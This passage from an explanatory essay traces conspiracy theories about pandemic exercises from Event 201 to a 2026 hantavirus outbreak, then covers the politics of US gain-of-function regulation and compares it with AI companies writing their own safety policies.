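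The remark about inputs was a small mistake. In late January nobody had good estimates for the new virus, and COVID soon proved to share the fictional disease's most important trait, which was that people who hardly felt ill could spread it. Anyone who later compared the two could conclude that the centre had been evasive.

The centre's statement that the exercise was not a prediction did not spread widely. In April 2020 Townhall's *Bill Gates May Have Predicted COVID-19* (2020) reported that the centre had "strangely claimed" this, and misdated the exercise to January. Friendlier writers also misunderstood where the figure of 65 million deaths came from. Nautilus' *The Good and Bad News of a Coronavirus Pandemic Model* called it "an estimate from a panel of health, security, and economic experts", though it described the figure as probably far too high. Even Full Fact's rebuttal, *Event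 201 didn’t predict the Covid-19 pandemic* (2020), says that the participants estimated the deaths, when the organisers had modelled them for the scenario. If careful fact-checkers partly missed the disclaimer, it is unlikely to dissuade people who want to believe the exercise was a prediction.

### A true event with a motive added later

The inference that the outbreak was planned starts from a real event, Event 201, which anyone can watch. Cohen and Decker (2022) observe in *‘The Next Pandemic’* that conspiracy stories do best when their tellers build them around real events and documents. Many people who share such material post a link, remark on the coincidence and invite others to "do their own research", without asserting anything themselves.

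The exercise's timing also drew suspicion, as did the famous names attached to it. Few people had strong feelings about Toner, but many already had a theory about Bill Gates. *COVID-19 Conspiracy Theories Discussion on Twitter*, a review of research on the subject, lists pandemic simulations and Gates's 2015 talk warning of a viral outbreak among the possible reasons the Gates theory caught on. The talk and the exercise came from the same worry about pandemics, but a suspicious viewer sees two separate clues.

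People who tell these stories usually add the motive last and change it easily. In an April 2020 video about Event 201, David Martin, the main speaker in the second *Plandemic* film, blamed people in the software, data and social media industries. By August he was mainly blaming government bodies, and accused the CDC of seeing a "gold strike" in its patent on the SARS virus. The CDC had said in 2003 that it wanted the patent to stop anyone else from locking researchers out. Martin kept the same conclusion even as he changed whom he blamed, which suggests that the motive was never what persuaded him.

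Some of what Willis says about profit is a different kind of complaint, a true one about a company's interests. A Johnson & Johnson vice president took part in the exercise, so a company with a stake in vaccines helped to discuss vaccine policy. The company went on to sell a COVID vaccine, though it promised to take no profit on it during the emergency. The centre had disclosed the connection by publishing the vice president's employer three days before the exercise.

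The evidence against foreknowledge is good, though not all of it is independent. The scenario differs from COVID in many details. It begins in Brazil, and its death toll is about twice the highest serious estimates for COVID. It also rules out a vaccine in the first year, while regulators approved real ones within twelve months of the first reports from Wuhan. Gelfand (2021) reports in *Emergency Response* that a member of the exercise team learned of the outbreak on New Year's Day 2020, when a colleague emailed her a post from ProMED, a public disease-reporting service. Gelfand wrote that account with the centre, so a sceptic can discount it. The 14 months of preparation are harder to dismiss. Whether the virus came from an animal or a laboratory accident is still unsettled, but nobody would have known in August 2018, when preparation began, that either would happen.

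A subtler version of the theory is harder to rebut. The German journalist Paul Schreyer points to the hosts' recommendations in mid-January 2020 and to the burst of media interest around the Davos meeting that followed. *New Research on Conspiracy Theories* recounts his description of a "pandemic machine" that people had built and rehearsed for years and that then began to run. He adds that this does not yet imply anyone planned the pandemic. Insinuation aside, part of his account is accurate, because preparedness organisations did rehearse for years and wanted their rehearsals to shape what governments did. Toner's dates don't settle whether those organisations had a legitimate claim to that influence.

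### How surprising was the match?

Experts had long expected trouble from coronaviruses. Donald Burke, an epidemiologist then at Johns Hopkins, listed them among serious pandemic threats in 1998, and SARS bore out his warning five years later. MERS, another deadly coronavirus, followed in 2012. Exercise designers choose from the viruses that worry experts, and real outbreaks tend to come from the same list. This is why Full Fact calls the match between the exercise and the pandemic "neither coincidence nor conspiracy", although the closeness of the dates was chance.

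A worked example shows how much luck it took. It is illustrative, and its inputs are assumptions, since nobody keeps a full count of exercises. Suppose that organisations around the world hold 20 public exercises a year, each choosing its pathogen evenly and independently from 8 families. Any one exercise has a 7 in 8 chance of missing the family that causes the next outbreak. The chance that all 20 miss is (7/8)^20, or about 7%, so the chance that at least one of them matches is

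1 − (7/8)^20 ≈ 93%.

A stricter test requires the fictional outbreak to begin in the right calendar month as well. There are then 8 × 12 = 96 equally likely combinations, and the chance of at least one match is

1 − (95/96)^20 ≈ 19%.

So a match in both virus family and month should turn up for about one outbreak in five, even though it would look uncanny.

People noticed the date of the Event 201 exercise, not a date in its scenario. If the 20 exercises are spread evenly over the year, five of them fall in the three months before any outbreak. On these assumptions, the chance of a coincidence like Event 201, where at least one of the five features the right virus family, is 1 − (7/8)^5, or about 49%.

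The match feels far less likely than it was because people calculate the odds for the one exercise they have heard of, which are 1 in 8 for matching the virus family alone. But they heard of that exercise only because it matched, and nobody made a film about the others.

These assumptions can make the estimated chance of a match too low or too high. Designers favour the families that experts fear, which makes a match more likely when one of those families causes the outbreak. They also copy one another, so 20 exercises may represent fewer than 20 independent guesses, which makes a match less likely. This kind of calculation can't prove that nobody planned an outbreak, but it does limit how much a match can count as evidence. If a match would happen half the time without a plot, seeing one can at most double the odds of a plot, which were already tiny.

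### SPARS, Clade X and the exercises that missed

After COVID, people searched the centre's older work for a pattern. In November 2020, an OpEdNews article grouped Event 201 with SPARS, a written scenario from 2017 about a fictional coronavirus that spreads from 2025 to 2028. The centre had made SPARS to train health officials in communicating with the public. A worry about coronaviruses at the centre would explain two coronavirus scenarios in two years just as well as the intent they can seem to reveal.

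Others read SPARS as a timetable for the next pandemic. Science Feedback's *Johns Hopkins report on the 2025 SPARS pandemic* examined the claim that "They already have the pandemic planned." *Simulation was not prep for a planned 2025 pandemic* (Cercone, 2023) reported that the centre's October 2022 exercise, Catastrophic Contagion, drew the same charge, again for 2025. Neither pandemic happened that year, which should count against the theory, but its supporters rarely see it that way.

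Clade X was interpreted in the same one-sided way. In this May 2018 exercise, the centre had officials respond to an invented virus that combined traits of parainfluenza and Nipah and killed 150 million people in the scenario. No such virus followed, and few people outside the field paid attention. After COVID arrived, proponents of the theory added Clade X to the series. They count an exercise that matches a later outbreak as proof of the plan and one that doesn't as proof of the habit, so no exercise could count against their theory.

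People drew this inference well before COVID. Skillset's *Event 201* compares the exercise to drills that took place on the days of the September 11 attacks and the London bombings of July 2005. Emergency planners hold so many drills that a disaster on almost any date will fall close to one.

### What the exercise needed

Some of the features that made Event 201 easy to turn into a story also made it work as an exercise. It needed a plausible virus, and any plausible virus might later cause a real outbreak. It needed senior players because the organisers wanted to educate the people who would make the decisions, and it needed business people because it was about cooperation with business. Gao's presence has probably fed more suspicion than any other player's, but a global exercise would have been less realistic without the head of China's disease agency.

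The organisers also needed a quick way to tell the players what was happening. Mock news does this well, though it did not have to look so much like television. Polished clips hold an audience's attention, but they also gave Willis material he could cut straight into footage of the real pandemic. A printed bulletin, or a clip with the word "fictional" on screen throughout, is much harder to reuse that way.

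The players needed to know that the pandemic was severe, but none of the four discussions seems to have depended on a final count of 65 million deaths. The centre also had reason to expect reporters to focus on the figure, because a newspaper had covered Clade X a year earlier under the headline *This mock pandemic killed 150 million people*. A range, or a measure such as hospital beds needed per city, would have put the same pressure on the players and given reporters a less striking headline.

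The famous co-hosts are the hardest choice to judge. They probably helped to recruit participants, and their names gave the recommendations more weight with governments and companies. But Open Philanthropy was paying, so the centre may not have needed the Gates name for money, and the name brought with it every existing theory about Gates. The World Economic Forum brought a similar problem. Its head of media, Yann Zopf, told O'Brien (2022), in *From Davos to death threats*, that the forum had received more death threats than he could count, and that most of the trouble came after its chairman published the book *COVID-19: The Great Reset*. The centre could not have foreseen that book, but it could have known that critics already saw Davos as a secret society, because the forum had spent years livestreaming its sessions to counter that impression.

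Given that history, cutting the players' discussions from the livestream was a poor choice. Live viewers saw the simulated disaster but not the powerful people deciding how to respond to it. The organisers may have wanted the players to speak freely, which is a fair reason, but they posted the recordings afterwards anyway.

The centre's *Tabletop Exercises* page now opens with a note that the scenarios and inputs are fictional. The note can do no harm, but the centre had said this all along. Its October 2019 announcement called the outbreak "fictional" in the first sentence.

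## The 2021 monkeypox exercise and the 2026 hantavirus outbreak

In October 2019, the Johns Hopkins centre had little reason to expect accusations of planning a pandemic. By March 2021, when NTI held its exercise with the Munich Security Conference, such accusations were predictable, because the second *Plandemic* film had come out seven months earlier. NTI's designers still chose a real virus, monkeypox, and set its fictional release only fourteen months ahead, in May 2022. That same month, doctors began finding monkeypox in countries where it did not normally spread.

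### A fictional attack with a date on it

Nineteen senior leaders and experts from Africa, the Americas, Asia and Europe took part online. In the scenario, terrorists attack the fictional country of Brinia with a laboratory strain of monkeypox (which WHO now calls mpox) that spreads more easily and is more dangerous than natural strains. The fictional outbreak starts on 15 May 2022, according to Full Fact's *Monkeypox simulation event doesn’t mean outbreak was planned* (2022). Within several weeks Brinia has 1,421 cases and four deaths.

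This was the third exercise in an annual series. The first two had featured flu-like diseases from Vestia and Aplea, which are also fictional places. For the third, NTI wanted a virus unlike the one that causes COVID, so that players would think about problems they had not already seen in the pandemic. It chose monkeypox from several options its advisers offered.

The fictional outbreak and the real one had a virus and a month in common, but little else.

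| | Fictional outbreak | Real outbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 15 May 2022, in Brinia | Early May 2022, in several countries |
| Virus | Engineered strain | West African strain, with no compelling evidence of engineering |
| Cases | Over 3 billion in 18 months | 27,814 confirmed by 10 August 2022 |
| Deaths | About 270 million | 11 |
| Deaths per 10,000 cases | About 900 | About 4 |

Even so, this match was closer than Event 201's. The earlier calculation suggests that about one outbreak in five should match some exercise in both virus family and starting month, but a match on the particular virus would be rarer.

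### Who spread NTI's report

NTI published a report on the exercise in 2021. On 19 May 2022, people began sharing links to it on Twitter, Reddit, Telegram, Facebook and the message board 4chan. By 23 May the links had circulated more than 30,000 times, according to Cohen and Decker of the investigations firm Memetica. Most of the popular posts promoting monkeypox conspiracy theories mentioned the exercise.

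Some of the people and outlets involved had already promoted the Event 201 story. The Russian state outlet RT posted about both exercises. On 23 May, the American broadcaster Glenn Beck, who had done a segment on Event 201 in 2020, discussed NTI's exercise and drew over 120,000 views on YouTube. The next day Global Research, a website that the US State Department calls a Russian proxy, carried an article from Robert F. Kennedy Jr.'s site that tied the exercise to the outbreak. People who shared the links as proof of a plot often blamed the Gates Foundation, although NTI and the Munich conference had run the exercise.

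Critics of NTI's judgement could have used another part of the same report. NTI recommended that governments set "triggers" for acting early in an outbreak, despite uncertainty and near-term costs, on what it called a "no-regrets" basis. By 2022 many people regretted some of what governments had done early in the COVID pandemic, and could fairly have asked which measures NTI meant. That question does not appear in the posts that Cohen and Decker describe.

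### NTI's reply

NTI answered the same month with a statement and a long page of questions and answers. This was better in most respects than the Johns Hopkins centre's response in January 2020, which was only a short denial. NTI put the awkward question in a sceptic's words: "Isn't it a strange coincidence that your exercise simulated a monkeypox outbreak". It answered that health authorities had documented the risk for years. Nigeria had had an outbreak since 2017, and Britain and the United States had found cases in 2021.

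NTI also explained how it had picked the virus, which the Johns Hopkins statement had not done. It said that the fictional virus was engineered and that there was no reason to believe the real one was. It did not expect the real virus to spread as fast as the fictional one or to kill as large a share of patients. Readers could check those predictions later, and by August they were holding up well.

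In its reply, NTI did not explain why its designers had set the attack in May 2022, the detail that made the overlap look uncanny, or say who had paid for the exercise. Its phrase "purely a coincidence" describes the month more accurately than the virus. Monkeypox, like the coronavirus in Event 201, was presumably an option because specialists already worried about it.

No one seems to have measured whether either reply worked. The Event 201 theory grew after the Johns Hopkins statement, and three months after NTI's reply, Full Fact was still finding a large number of Facebook posts that cited the monkeypox exercise as proof of a plan. This is weak evidence that the replies failed, because there might have been more posts without NTI's reply, and people who read it and lost interest would have left no trace. To find out, researchers would have to show such a reply to some people and withhold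 it from others, as they have done with the messages that a later section describes.

NTI's page did help fact-checkers. Full Fact quoted NTI's reasons for choosing monkeypox. In the case of Event 201, FactCheck.org got the equivalent facts from Eric Toner months after the rumours began.

### Disease X

Since 2018 WHO has used the name "Disease X" for an unidentified pathogen that could cause a serious epidemic. The placeholder is meant to remind planners that the next threat may not be on their list. In January 2024 the World Economic Forum held a session at Davos on preparing for Disease X, and social media users thought the name referred to a disease the Forum already had.

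No outbreak was under way, so people had no virus to compare with the session's subject and turned to older material. That same month, Instagram users were circulating SPARS, a 2017 scenario that the Johns Hopkins centre had made publicly available online. Science Feedback quotes one of their claims: "there’s an 89-page pdf about how they’ll push everything".

### Exercise Pegasus and meningitis in Kent

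In the autumn of 2025 the British government ran Exercise Pegasus, the largest pandemic simulation in the country's history. Every government department took part, along with the devolved governments and the local forums that coordinate emergency services. According to the Department of Health and Social Care's *Pandemic Preparedness* (2025), participants worked through the emergence of a disease on 18 September, its containment on 9 October and its mitigation on 30 October. The organisers invented the disease, a new enterovirus from a fictional island, which should have protected them from the kind of match with a real outbreak that had troubled NTI.

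People still looked for an outbreak to link to Exercise Pegasus. In the Substack post *'Exercise Pegasus'*, diamondz passed on comparisons with Event 201 and warnings of "another 'plandemic'" with no outbreak to point to. Full Fact's *What was Exercise Pegasus* (2026) reports that after meningitis B broke out in Kent in March 2026, posts implying a connection with Pegasus received thousands of shares.

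Meningitis B is a bacterial disease, and Pegasus was about a virus. The posts linked the two by citing the ministerial statement announcing the end of the exercise, which said that enteroviruses usually cause mild illness but can lead to "serious conditions such as meningitis". Users shared screenshots of that sentence from the parliamentary record. They also found that Kent County Council had published a document about Pegasus. One user wrote that "coincidences after coincidences are NOT coincidences!!!" Many other councils had published documents about Pegasus too, because the exercise was national.

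A government spokesperson told Full Fact that the claims were "nothing more than conspiracy theory nonsense", then added that the exercise had covered the whole country and had featured a different disease. Those two facts were much more useful than the insult, from which someone honestly wondering about the Kent document would have learned only that the government thought them a fool.

### Exercise Polaris and the MV Hondius

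WHO has also used invented diseases in its recent exercises. The scenario for the first Exercise Polaris, in April 2025, began with scientists finding a woolly mammoth's remains in the Arctic and catching "mammothpox", a made-up relative of smallpox, according to The Independent's *WHO tests the world’s pandemic response with fictional ‘mammothpox’ outbreak* (2025). Polaris II, on 22 and 23 April 2026, used a fictional bacterium. WHO's *Practicing today for tomorrow’s emergencies* (2026) describes how 600 emergency experts from 26 countries and territories practised sharing information and sending staff where they were needed.

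Nine days after Polaris II ended, Britain told WHO about a cluster of severe illness on the MV Hondius, a Dutch cruise ship in the Atlantic. The cause was the Andes virus, a hantavirus that people normally catch from rodents and only occasionally from each other. WHO (2026) had counted 13 cases and three deaths by 2 July, all among people who had travelled on the ship, and declared the outbreak contained.

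Many people treated the exercise as a clue. The New American's *Hantavirus* reported that many found "eerie parallels" between Polaris II and events on the ship. On Substack, fallofthecabalofficial (2026) wrote in *Hantavirus* that WHO's exercise was "immediately followed by a fresh outbreak of a new virus", and also mentioned Pegasus. But scientists have known of the Andes virus since the 1990s, and Polaris II did not involve a virus.

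The order of events also does not fit the theory. The ship left Argentina on 1 April, and WHO thinks the first patients probably caught the virus on land before boarding. If so, the virus had been aboard for three weeks when Polaris II began. WHO has not established exactly where or how those patients caught it, but Science Feedback's *Hantavirus outbreak reignites COVID misinformation tropes* reports that the virus's genome points to a strain that circulates naturally in Chilean and Argentine rodents.

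Murić (2026), in *The World Cup Is Not a “Stage” for Faking a Pandemic*, traced a Telegram post of 22 May claiming that the football World Cup would be the "perfect stage" for simulating a mass infection. The post called this future simulation "Exercise Polaris II", although the real Polaris II had finished a month earlier.

Critics could have truthfully pointed out that the Gates Foundation helps fund the Global Health Emergency Corps, the scheme for coordinating emergency staff that Polaris tests. WHO discloses this at the foot of *Countries showcase global health emergency response and coordination capacities* (2026). It is reasonable to ask how much a private donor should shape WHO's emergency work, but the grant is no evidence that anyone planned an outbreak.

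### Vaccine research as proof

Exercises were only part of the supposed evidence in 2026. A July 2024 article had described how the drug company Moderna and a Korean university were working on a hantavirus vaccine. A user on X posted a screenshot of it with the words "You’ll never guess who has been working on an mRNA hantavirus vaccine…". *Staged claims and Israeli hoaxes* (Nilsson-Julien and Paternoster, 2026) reports that the post drew more than 4 million views. The project was still too early for human trials. Amesh Adalja of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security told Nilsson-Julien and Paternoster that companies work on hantavirus vaccines because the virus has been a known threat for decades. He was correct, but anyone who believed the Event 201 story would have dismissed his answer because of his employer.

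Familiar figures returned too. Media Matters' *Right-wing figures are spreading “plandemic” conspiracy theories about the hantavirus* quotes Mikki Willis, who made the *Plandemic* films, as saying that "they" were going to "try this again". Willis also falsely claimed that Pfizer had a vaccine ready. The podcaster Sherri Tenpenny hinted that WHO's motive was to help its stalled treaty talks. Another podcaster, Benny Johnson, called the virus "an op to rig elections" six months before the American midterms. Media Matters is a liberal group that monitors conservative media, so its list is good evidence of who made these claims but not of how common they were.

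Some of the accusers had interests of their own. Peter McCullough, a cardiologist, claimed that WHO had planned the outbreak, and he recommended ivermectin, an antiparasitic drug, as a treatment. No clinical evidence shows that it works against hantavirus. Science Feedback's *Infectious disease outbreaks* points out that McCullough is chief scientific officer of a company that sells ivermectin. People who suspect vaccine makers of profiting from an outbreak have the same reason to be wary of him.

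### How widely the claim travelled

The planned-outbreak theory may have been less popular in 2026 than all this suggests. KFF's *Hantavirus Outbreak Revives COVID-Era False Health Claims* describes it as "less widespread than other false health claims" about the outbreak, such as the claims that ivermectin cures hantavirus and that COVID vaccines had caused it. KFF relied on its own media monitoring and gave no counts.

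European fact-checkers, however, listed four false stories as the biggest of May, and the first was the claim that the hantavirus outbreak was staged. The list appears in *Hantavirus disinformation rekindles COVID and vaccines conspiracy theories* (2026), from the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), an EU-funded network that asks its members each month which false stories circulated most widely.

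Both findings could be right, because KFF compared the theory with other hantavirus claims and mostly follows American health debates, while EDMO compared single stories on every subject across Europe. EDMO's category includes both the claim that the outbreak was faked, with actors playing passengers, and the claim that someone had released a real virus. Its ranking also depends on what 32 fact-checking organisations noticed and chose to report. Neither body measured how many people believed the theory. The Moderna post's 4 million views do not measure belief either, since they include views by people who were laughing at it.

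### A theory that no longer needs a match

Event 201 featured a virus from the same family as the one in the outbreak that followed, and NTI's exercise matched the later outbreak in both virus and month. Believers in the theory have since relied on much weaker similarities. They linked Pegasus to Kent through one word and the name of a county, and Polaris II only through its timing. Genetic Literacy Project's *Hantavirus revives COVID-era conspiracies and distrust in public health* (2026) quotes the epidemiologist Katrine Wallace, who calls hantavirus misinformation "a standing online ecosystem" that is "ready to plug and play" when a health threat appears. KFF adds that the same accounts often reuse their framing from one outbreak to the next.

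People who already suspect that outbreaks are planned can treat any preparedness exercise as evidence. A national simulation produces ministerial statements, council papers and slides, and a reader will find a symptom or place name in them that fits the next outbreak. Health agencies respond to outbreaks constantly, so another will soon follow.

A close match between the exercise and the outbreak may still help the story spread. Links to NTI's report circulated over 30,000 times within days, whereas Full Fact describes "thousands of shares" for the posts about Pegasus. But these figures are hard to compare, because Cohen and Decker counted links across many platforms, while Full Fact described only posts it had seen. Monkeypox was also international news, while the meningitis outbreak was in one English county. Fact-checkers have little reason to write about an exercise that nobody has accused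 of anything, so we cannot tell from their articles how often organisers avoid accusations by using an invented disease.

An invented disease makes the false claim easier to answer. The British government could say in one sentence that Pegasus was about a different illness, while NTI needed a page. NTI could have avoided part of its problem without weakening the exercise by calling the start of its outbreak "day 1" instead of naming a month, since its questions to players did not depend on the month.

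Organisers can also prepare an explanation before anyone asks for it. When the Kent rumours began, the government had not yet published its full findings from Pegasus, so people had only fragments of information. In January, a minister told the Lords that the full report would follow this winter, after a final phase on recovery (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Officials now know how some readers will use it, and could explain in its opening pages why they chose an enterovirus and why the papers name so many counties.

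## Gain-of-function research: experts setting the rules for their own work

Unlike exercises such as Event 201 and Exercise Pegasus, laboratory work on dangerous viruses could in principle start an outbreak through an accident. Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger traits. Most of it is harmless, and the policy dispute is about the small part that may make a pathogen more dangerous. Specialists argued over that part for years before COVID, mostly with one another, and they played a large role in writing the rules. In 2026 the White House replaced those rules with a ban on federal funding for the most disputed work.

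### Two bird flu papers

In the spring of 2012, *Nature* and *Science* each published an experiment in which researchers had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, a common stand-in for people in flu research. According to *Gain-of-function research* (Schmidt, 2021), the virus at the time infected only people who ate or handled infected poultry, but it killed more than half of those known to have caught it. The researchers hoped to learn whether H5N1 could become a pandemic threat on its own, so that governments could prepare. Critics worried that the published methods could be used to make a weapon.

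Before publication, the papers went to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of experts that advises the US government. *How Virologists Lost the Gain-of-Function Debate*, a spring 2025 essay in The New Atlantis, recounts that the board first advised unanimously that the journals report the findings but leave out the exact genetic changes, then reversed itself and recommended publishing both papers with some revisions. David Relman, a microbiologist on the board, dissented. Supporters of publication included Francis Collins, who ran the National Institutes of Health (NIH), and Anthony Fauci, whose institute within NIH had paid for the experiments.

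H5N1 researchers had meanwhile taken the danger seriously enough to halt this work voluntarily. But scientists and the agencies that funded them decided when to stop, when to resume and what to publish. The researchers resumed about a month before the government released new rules for the work, Yandell reported in *Regulating Dangerous Research*.

### Accidents, a pause and a review panel

In June 2014, poor safety practices at the CDC exposed some of its researchers to anthrax. In July the agency mistakenly shipped samples contaminated with H5N1 to another laboratory, and smallpox samples turned up in a cardboard box on NIH's campus. These incidents showed that respected laboratories make mistakes, though none involved altered viruses. That autumn the government paused funding for gain-of-function work on flu, SARS and MERS while experts assessed the risks and benefits.

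The experts could not agree on risk estimates. When the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch presented some at a 2015 workshop, the Dutch virologist Ron Fouchier replied, "I prefer no numbers rather than ridiculous numbers that make no sense."

A small calculation shows why they were stuck. Michael Imperiale, a virologist who defends the research, puts the number of laboratories doing the most worrying kind at perhaps a dozen worldwide, according to Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024). Suppose that 12 laboratories work for ten years, which makes 120 laboratory-years, and that the chance of an accident starting a pandemic is one in 1,000 per laboratory-year. (That rate is invented for illustration.) The chance of at least one such pandemic over the decade is then

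1 − (999/1,000)^120 ≈ 11%.

With a rate of one in a million, the answer falls to about 0.01%. The first result would persuade most people to stop the work, while with the second, people could still argue about its benefits. Serious accidents are too rare to show which rate is more accurate.

The pause ended in 2017 with a new framework. If NIH or another funding agency thought that a project might create or use an enhanced pathogen with pandemic potential, it referred the project to a review committee and then made the final funding decision itself. The committee does not appear to have rejected anything outright. Two older projects resumed, and the committee approved a third with changes, though its funding eventually went to other approaches. The weak point was the referral, because the agency that wanted to fund a project also decided whether the committee would review it. The EcoHealth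 Alliance's coronavirus research with a Wuhan laboratory, which the next section covers, never reached the committee.

In January 2020 the government asked its advisory board to review these rules. The pandemic interrupted that work, and a new policy did not appear until May 2024. It extended special review to more experiments but was narrower than a 2023 proposal, according to *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024), a *Science* report carried by the University of Nebraska Medical Center. Lipsitch told Zimmer and Mueller (2024) that he would give the policy an A minus, but he was disappointed that the government would not tell the public much about the risky projects.

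### The ban

In May 2025, the month that policy was due to take effect, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, promising to stop "dangerous gain-of-function research". NIH said it would end support for such work in countries of concern or with weak oversight, and suspend the rest, according to a notice the University of Maine passed on to its researchers. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) reports that the suspensions covered 40 projects, about half of them related to tuberculosis. Tuberculosis is an odd focus for a pandemic policy because it spreads slowly and doctors can treat it.

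The administration then missed its own deadlines for replacing the 2024 policy. Bryce Nickels, a Rutgers geneticist who had advised NIH on the new rules until it let him go that August, told Reason (2025) that the delay was "very disappointing".

The US government released the replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), on 20 July 2026. It lists seven outcomes, including making a pathogen spread more easily, changing which species it can infect, and recreating an extinct pathogen. The policy bans federal funding for any experiment that could seriously harm society and either aims at one of these outcomes or has a "substantial risk" of producing it. If an experiment only "could potentially" produce such an outcome, a single independent board must review it before an agency can fund it. Whether an experiment is banned or reviewed therefore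 depends on how a scientist, and later the board, interprets "substantial risk" and "could potentially".

Agencies had until mid-October to set up the board and until mid-November to issue guidance, and research institutions have until mid-January 2027 to create their own review panels. In September, NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* still listed the flagged projects as paused until the agency had set its own requirements. For now, the ban does not cover privately funded work. The policy leaves it to a working group and notes that stopping it would take new legislation.

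### The case against the virologists

*The New Atlantis* argues that virologists lost because they treated a political question as a technical one. A patient in a drug trial consents to the risk, but nobody can ask everyone on Earth to consent to a virology experiment. Specialists can estimate how likely an accident is and what researchers might learn, but even better estimates would not give them special authority on how much danger other people should accept in return. In the terms used earlier, this complaint is more about legitimacy than trust, because it would hold even if every virologist were honest and careful.

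According to the essay, virologists never made a forceful public case for their taxpayer-funded experiments. They debated policy at length, but in technical language, in journals and government committees. Most people first heard of the research as a possible cause of a pandemic. When the politics turned against them, the virologists had few allies outside their own institutions.

The essay also faults the critics of the research, who relied on the same risk-benefit analysis and often ended up disputing the method.

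### The virologists' reply

Defenders of gain-of-function research point to what it has produced. *Summary of "Understanding the Global Gain-of-Function Research Landscape"*, from CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, counts about 7,000 publications that use methods for adding or removing functions. It says this work has contributed to advances in vaccines and gene therapy, and that only a subset involves highly dangerous pathogens. Imperiale and two colleagues argued in 2014 that basic knowledge should also count as a benefit, even though nobody can quantify it.

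This is a good argument against a broad ban but a weaker one for the ferret experiments. Most of the 7,000 papers carry no pandemic risk, and a cancer treatment made with related methods doesn't show that anyone needed to make bird flu more contagious. Critics of those experiments said safer methods, such as working with weakened viruses or isolated parts of them, could often answer the same questions.

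The complaint about vague wording is stronger. Researchers can make a pathogen more dangerous by accident, as two Australians did in the early 2000s when they altered mousepox while trying to make a contraceptive for mice. Work meant to weaken a dangerous virus can also cause an outbreak if the original escapes. A rule based on the scientist's aim will miss some of these cases, and a rule broad enough to catch them all will cover a great deal of ordinary biology. But researchers once benefited from the vagueness. Ralph Baric, a leader of the EcoHealth project, suggested that the project escaped the 2014 pause because its virus was already adapted to human cells, so the experiments did not count as gain of function.

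Politicised rules can also make laboratories less safe. David Gillum, who has worked in biosafety for more than 30 years, thinks high-risk research needs oversight. But his *Better Biosecurity for the Bioeconomy* (2025) reports that after the executive order some researchers dropped promising work or took it abroad, while others reworded their grant proposals vaguely to avoid review. Vague proposals make it harder for reviewers to spot dangers. Commenting on the 2026 policy, Allen Segal, chief strategy officer of the American Society for Microbiology, told CIDRAP (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*) that the country should invest in facilities and training instead of prohibiting research that helps to detect and treat illness.

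### Critics who lost as well

Many of the biosecurity experts who had spent a decade warning about this research don't see the ban as a victory. Lipsitch told Reardon (2026), in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, that the new policy could turn out anywhere from "too permissive to too restrictive". Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, thinks it is meant to discourage any research connected with infectious disease. Lipsitch had liked most of the 2024 policy, which was gone within about a year.

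In 2014, Thomas Inglesby and Lipsitch called for a moratorium on experiments meant to create new pathogens with pandemic potential. Six years later, strangers accused the centre Inglesby directs of planning COVID because it had run Event 201. Some of them also believed that scientists had built the virus in a laboratory, the danger he had warned about. His public record did little to counter the belief that everyone who worked on pandemics was on the same side.

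### Would asking the public have changed the outcome?

The history of another technique counts against *The New Atlantis*. In 1975, biologists met at Asilomar in California to agree on rules for recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. Critics have called the meeting technocratic, a way for experts to limit public participation and avoid heavier regulation. Yet NIH's guidelines, which grew out of the same debate, lasted for almost 50 years. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed a replacement only this August. Specialists can evidently keep rules that they largely wrote themselves for half a century if nothing goes badly wrong. (Recombinant DNA also led to medicines and a large industry, so it had friends that the ferret experiments never had.)

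Scientists still dispute COVID's origin, but once a laboratory accident was a serious possibility, people had reason to be angry about pathogen research even if they had never thought about who should set its rules. Even a natural origin would have left virologists in a weaker position, because everyone had now seen what a pandemic does. Imperiale and his colleague Arturo Casadevall conceded in August 2020 that their opponents had been right about how unprepared the world was.

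It took both the suspicion about Wuhan and a change of government to produce the ban. The origin dispute was already four years old when the expert-written rules came out in May 2024, and those rules would probably have taken effect if Trump had lost that November.

Earlier public involvement would probably have helped in a narrower way. A congressional committee or a citizens' panel reviewing the 2017 framework might well have asked why the funding agency chose which projects to refer. If an independent body had examined the Wuhan grant, virologists would have had a better answer in 2021 than that the rules did not cover it. But virologists could have pushed for independent review without the public, by supporting the biosafety experts who were already complaining that the process was neither transparent nor accountable enough. The pandemic's disputed origin made a backlash very likely,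 and with so little review on record, virologists had little to say in response.

The 2026 ban began with an executive order, not with the public deliberation that *The New Atlantis* wanted. NIH has come closer with its new draft biosafety policy. It held six regional listening sessions before writing the draft and took public comments on it until 19 October. It is too early to know whether people will accept the resulting rules more readily.

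### AI companies and their own safety rules

The closest parallel in AI is companies setting safety rules for their own frontier models, the most capable systems. Anthropic published the first major policy of this kind in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed. Under these policies, a company generally names dangerous abilities, such as giving real help to someone making a biological weapon, and tests its models for them. If a model reaches a set threshold, the company promises stronger safeguards before releasing it, or in some cases before developing it further.

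Each AI company chooses the thresholds in its own safety policy, runs many of the tests, interprets the results and can rewrite the policy. Outside groups such as METR also test some models, with the companies' permission. This arrangement has the same weakness as the 2017 framework for pathogens, because the organisation that wants to go ahead also decides whether its project is dangerous enough to need special treatment. Unlike the AI companies, though, NIH was a public agency with no product to sell.

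AI companies can give the same reply as the virologists, and parts of it are reasonable. Their staff know the models best, and an outsider's rule could easily be too vague to follow or out of date within months. The companies also wrote these policies when no American law required them to. But none of this gives a company the right to decide how much risk everyone else should run.

The federal government has become more involved this year, so far only with developers' consent. An executive order in June set up a process for officials to vet the most advanced models for national security risks for up to a month before release, as Newsday (2026) reported. In September a coalition of advocacy groups complained that the framework behind this process was confidential. In a letter published by ARI (2026), they urged the president to release it and said that such rules should be "developed in a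 transparent manner". *The New Atlantis* had made much the same complaint about virologists.

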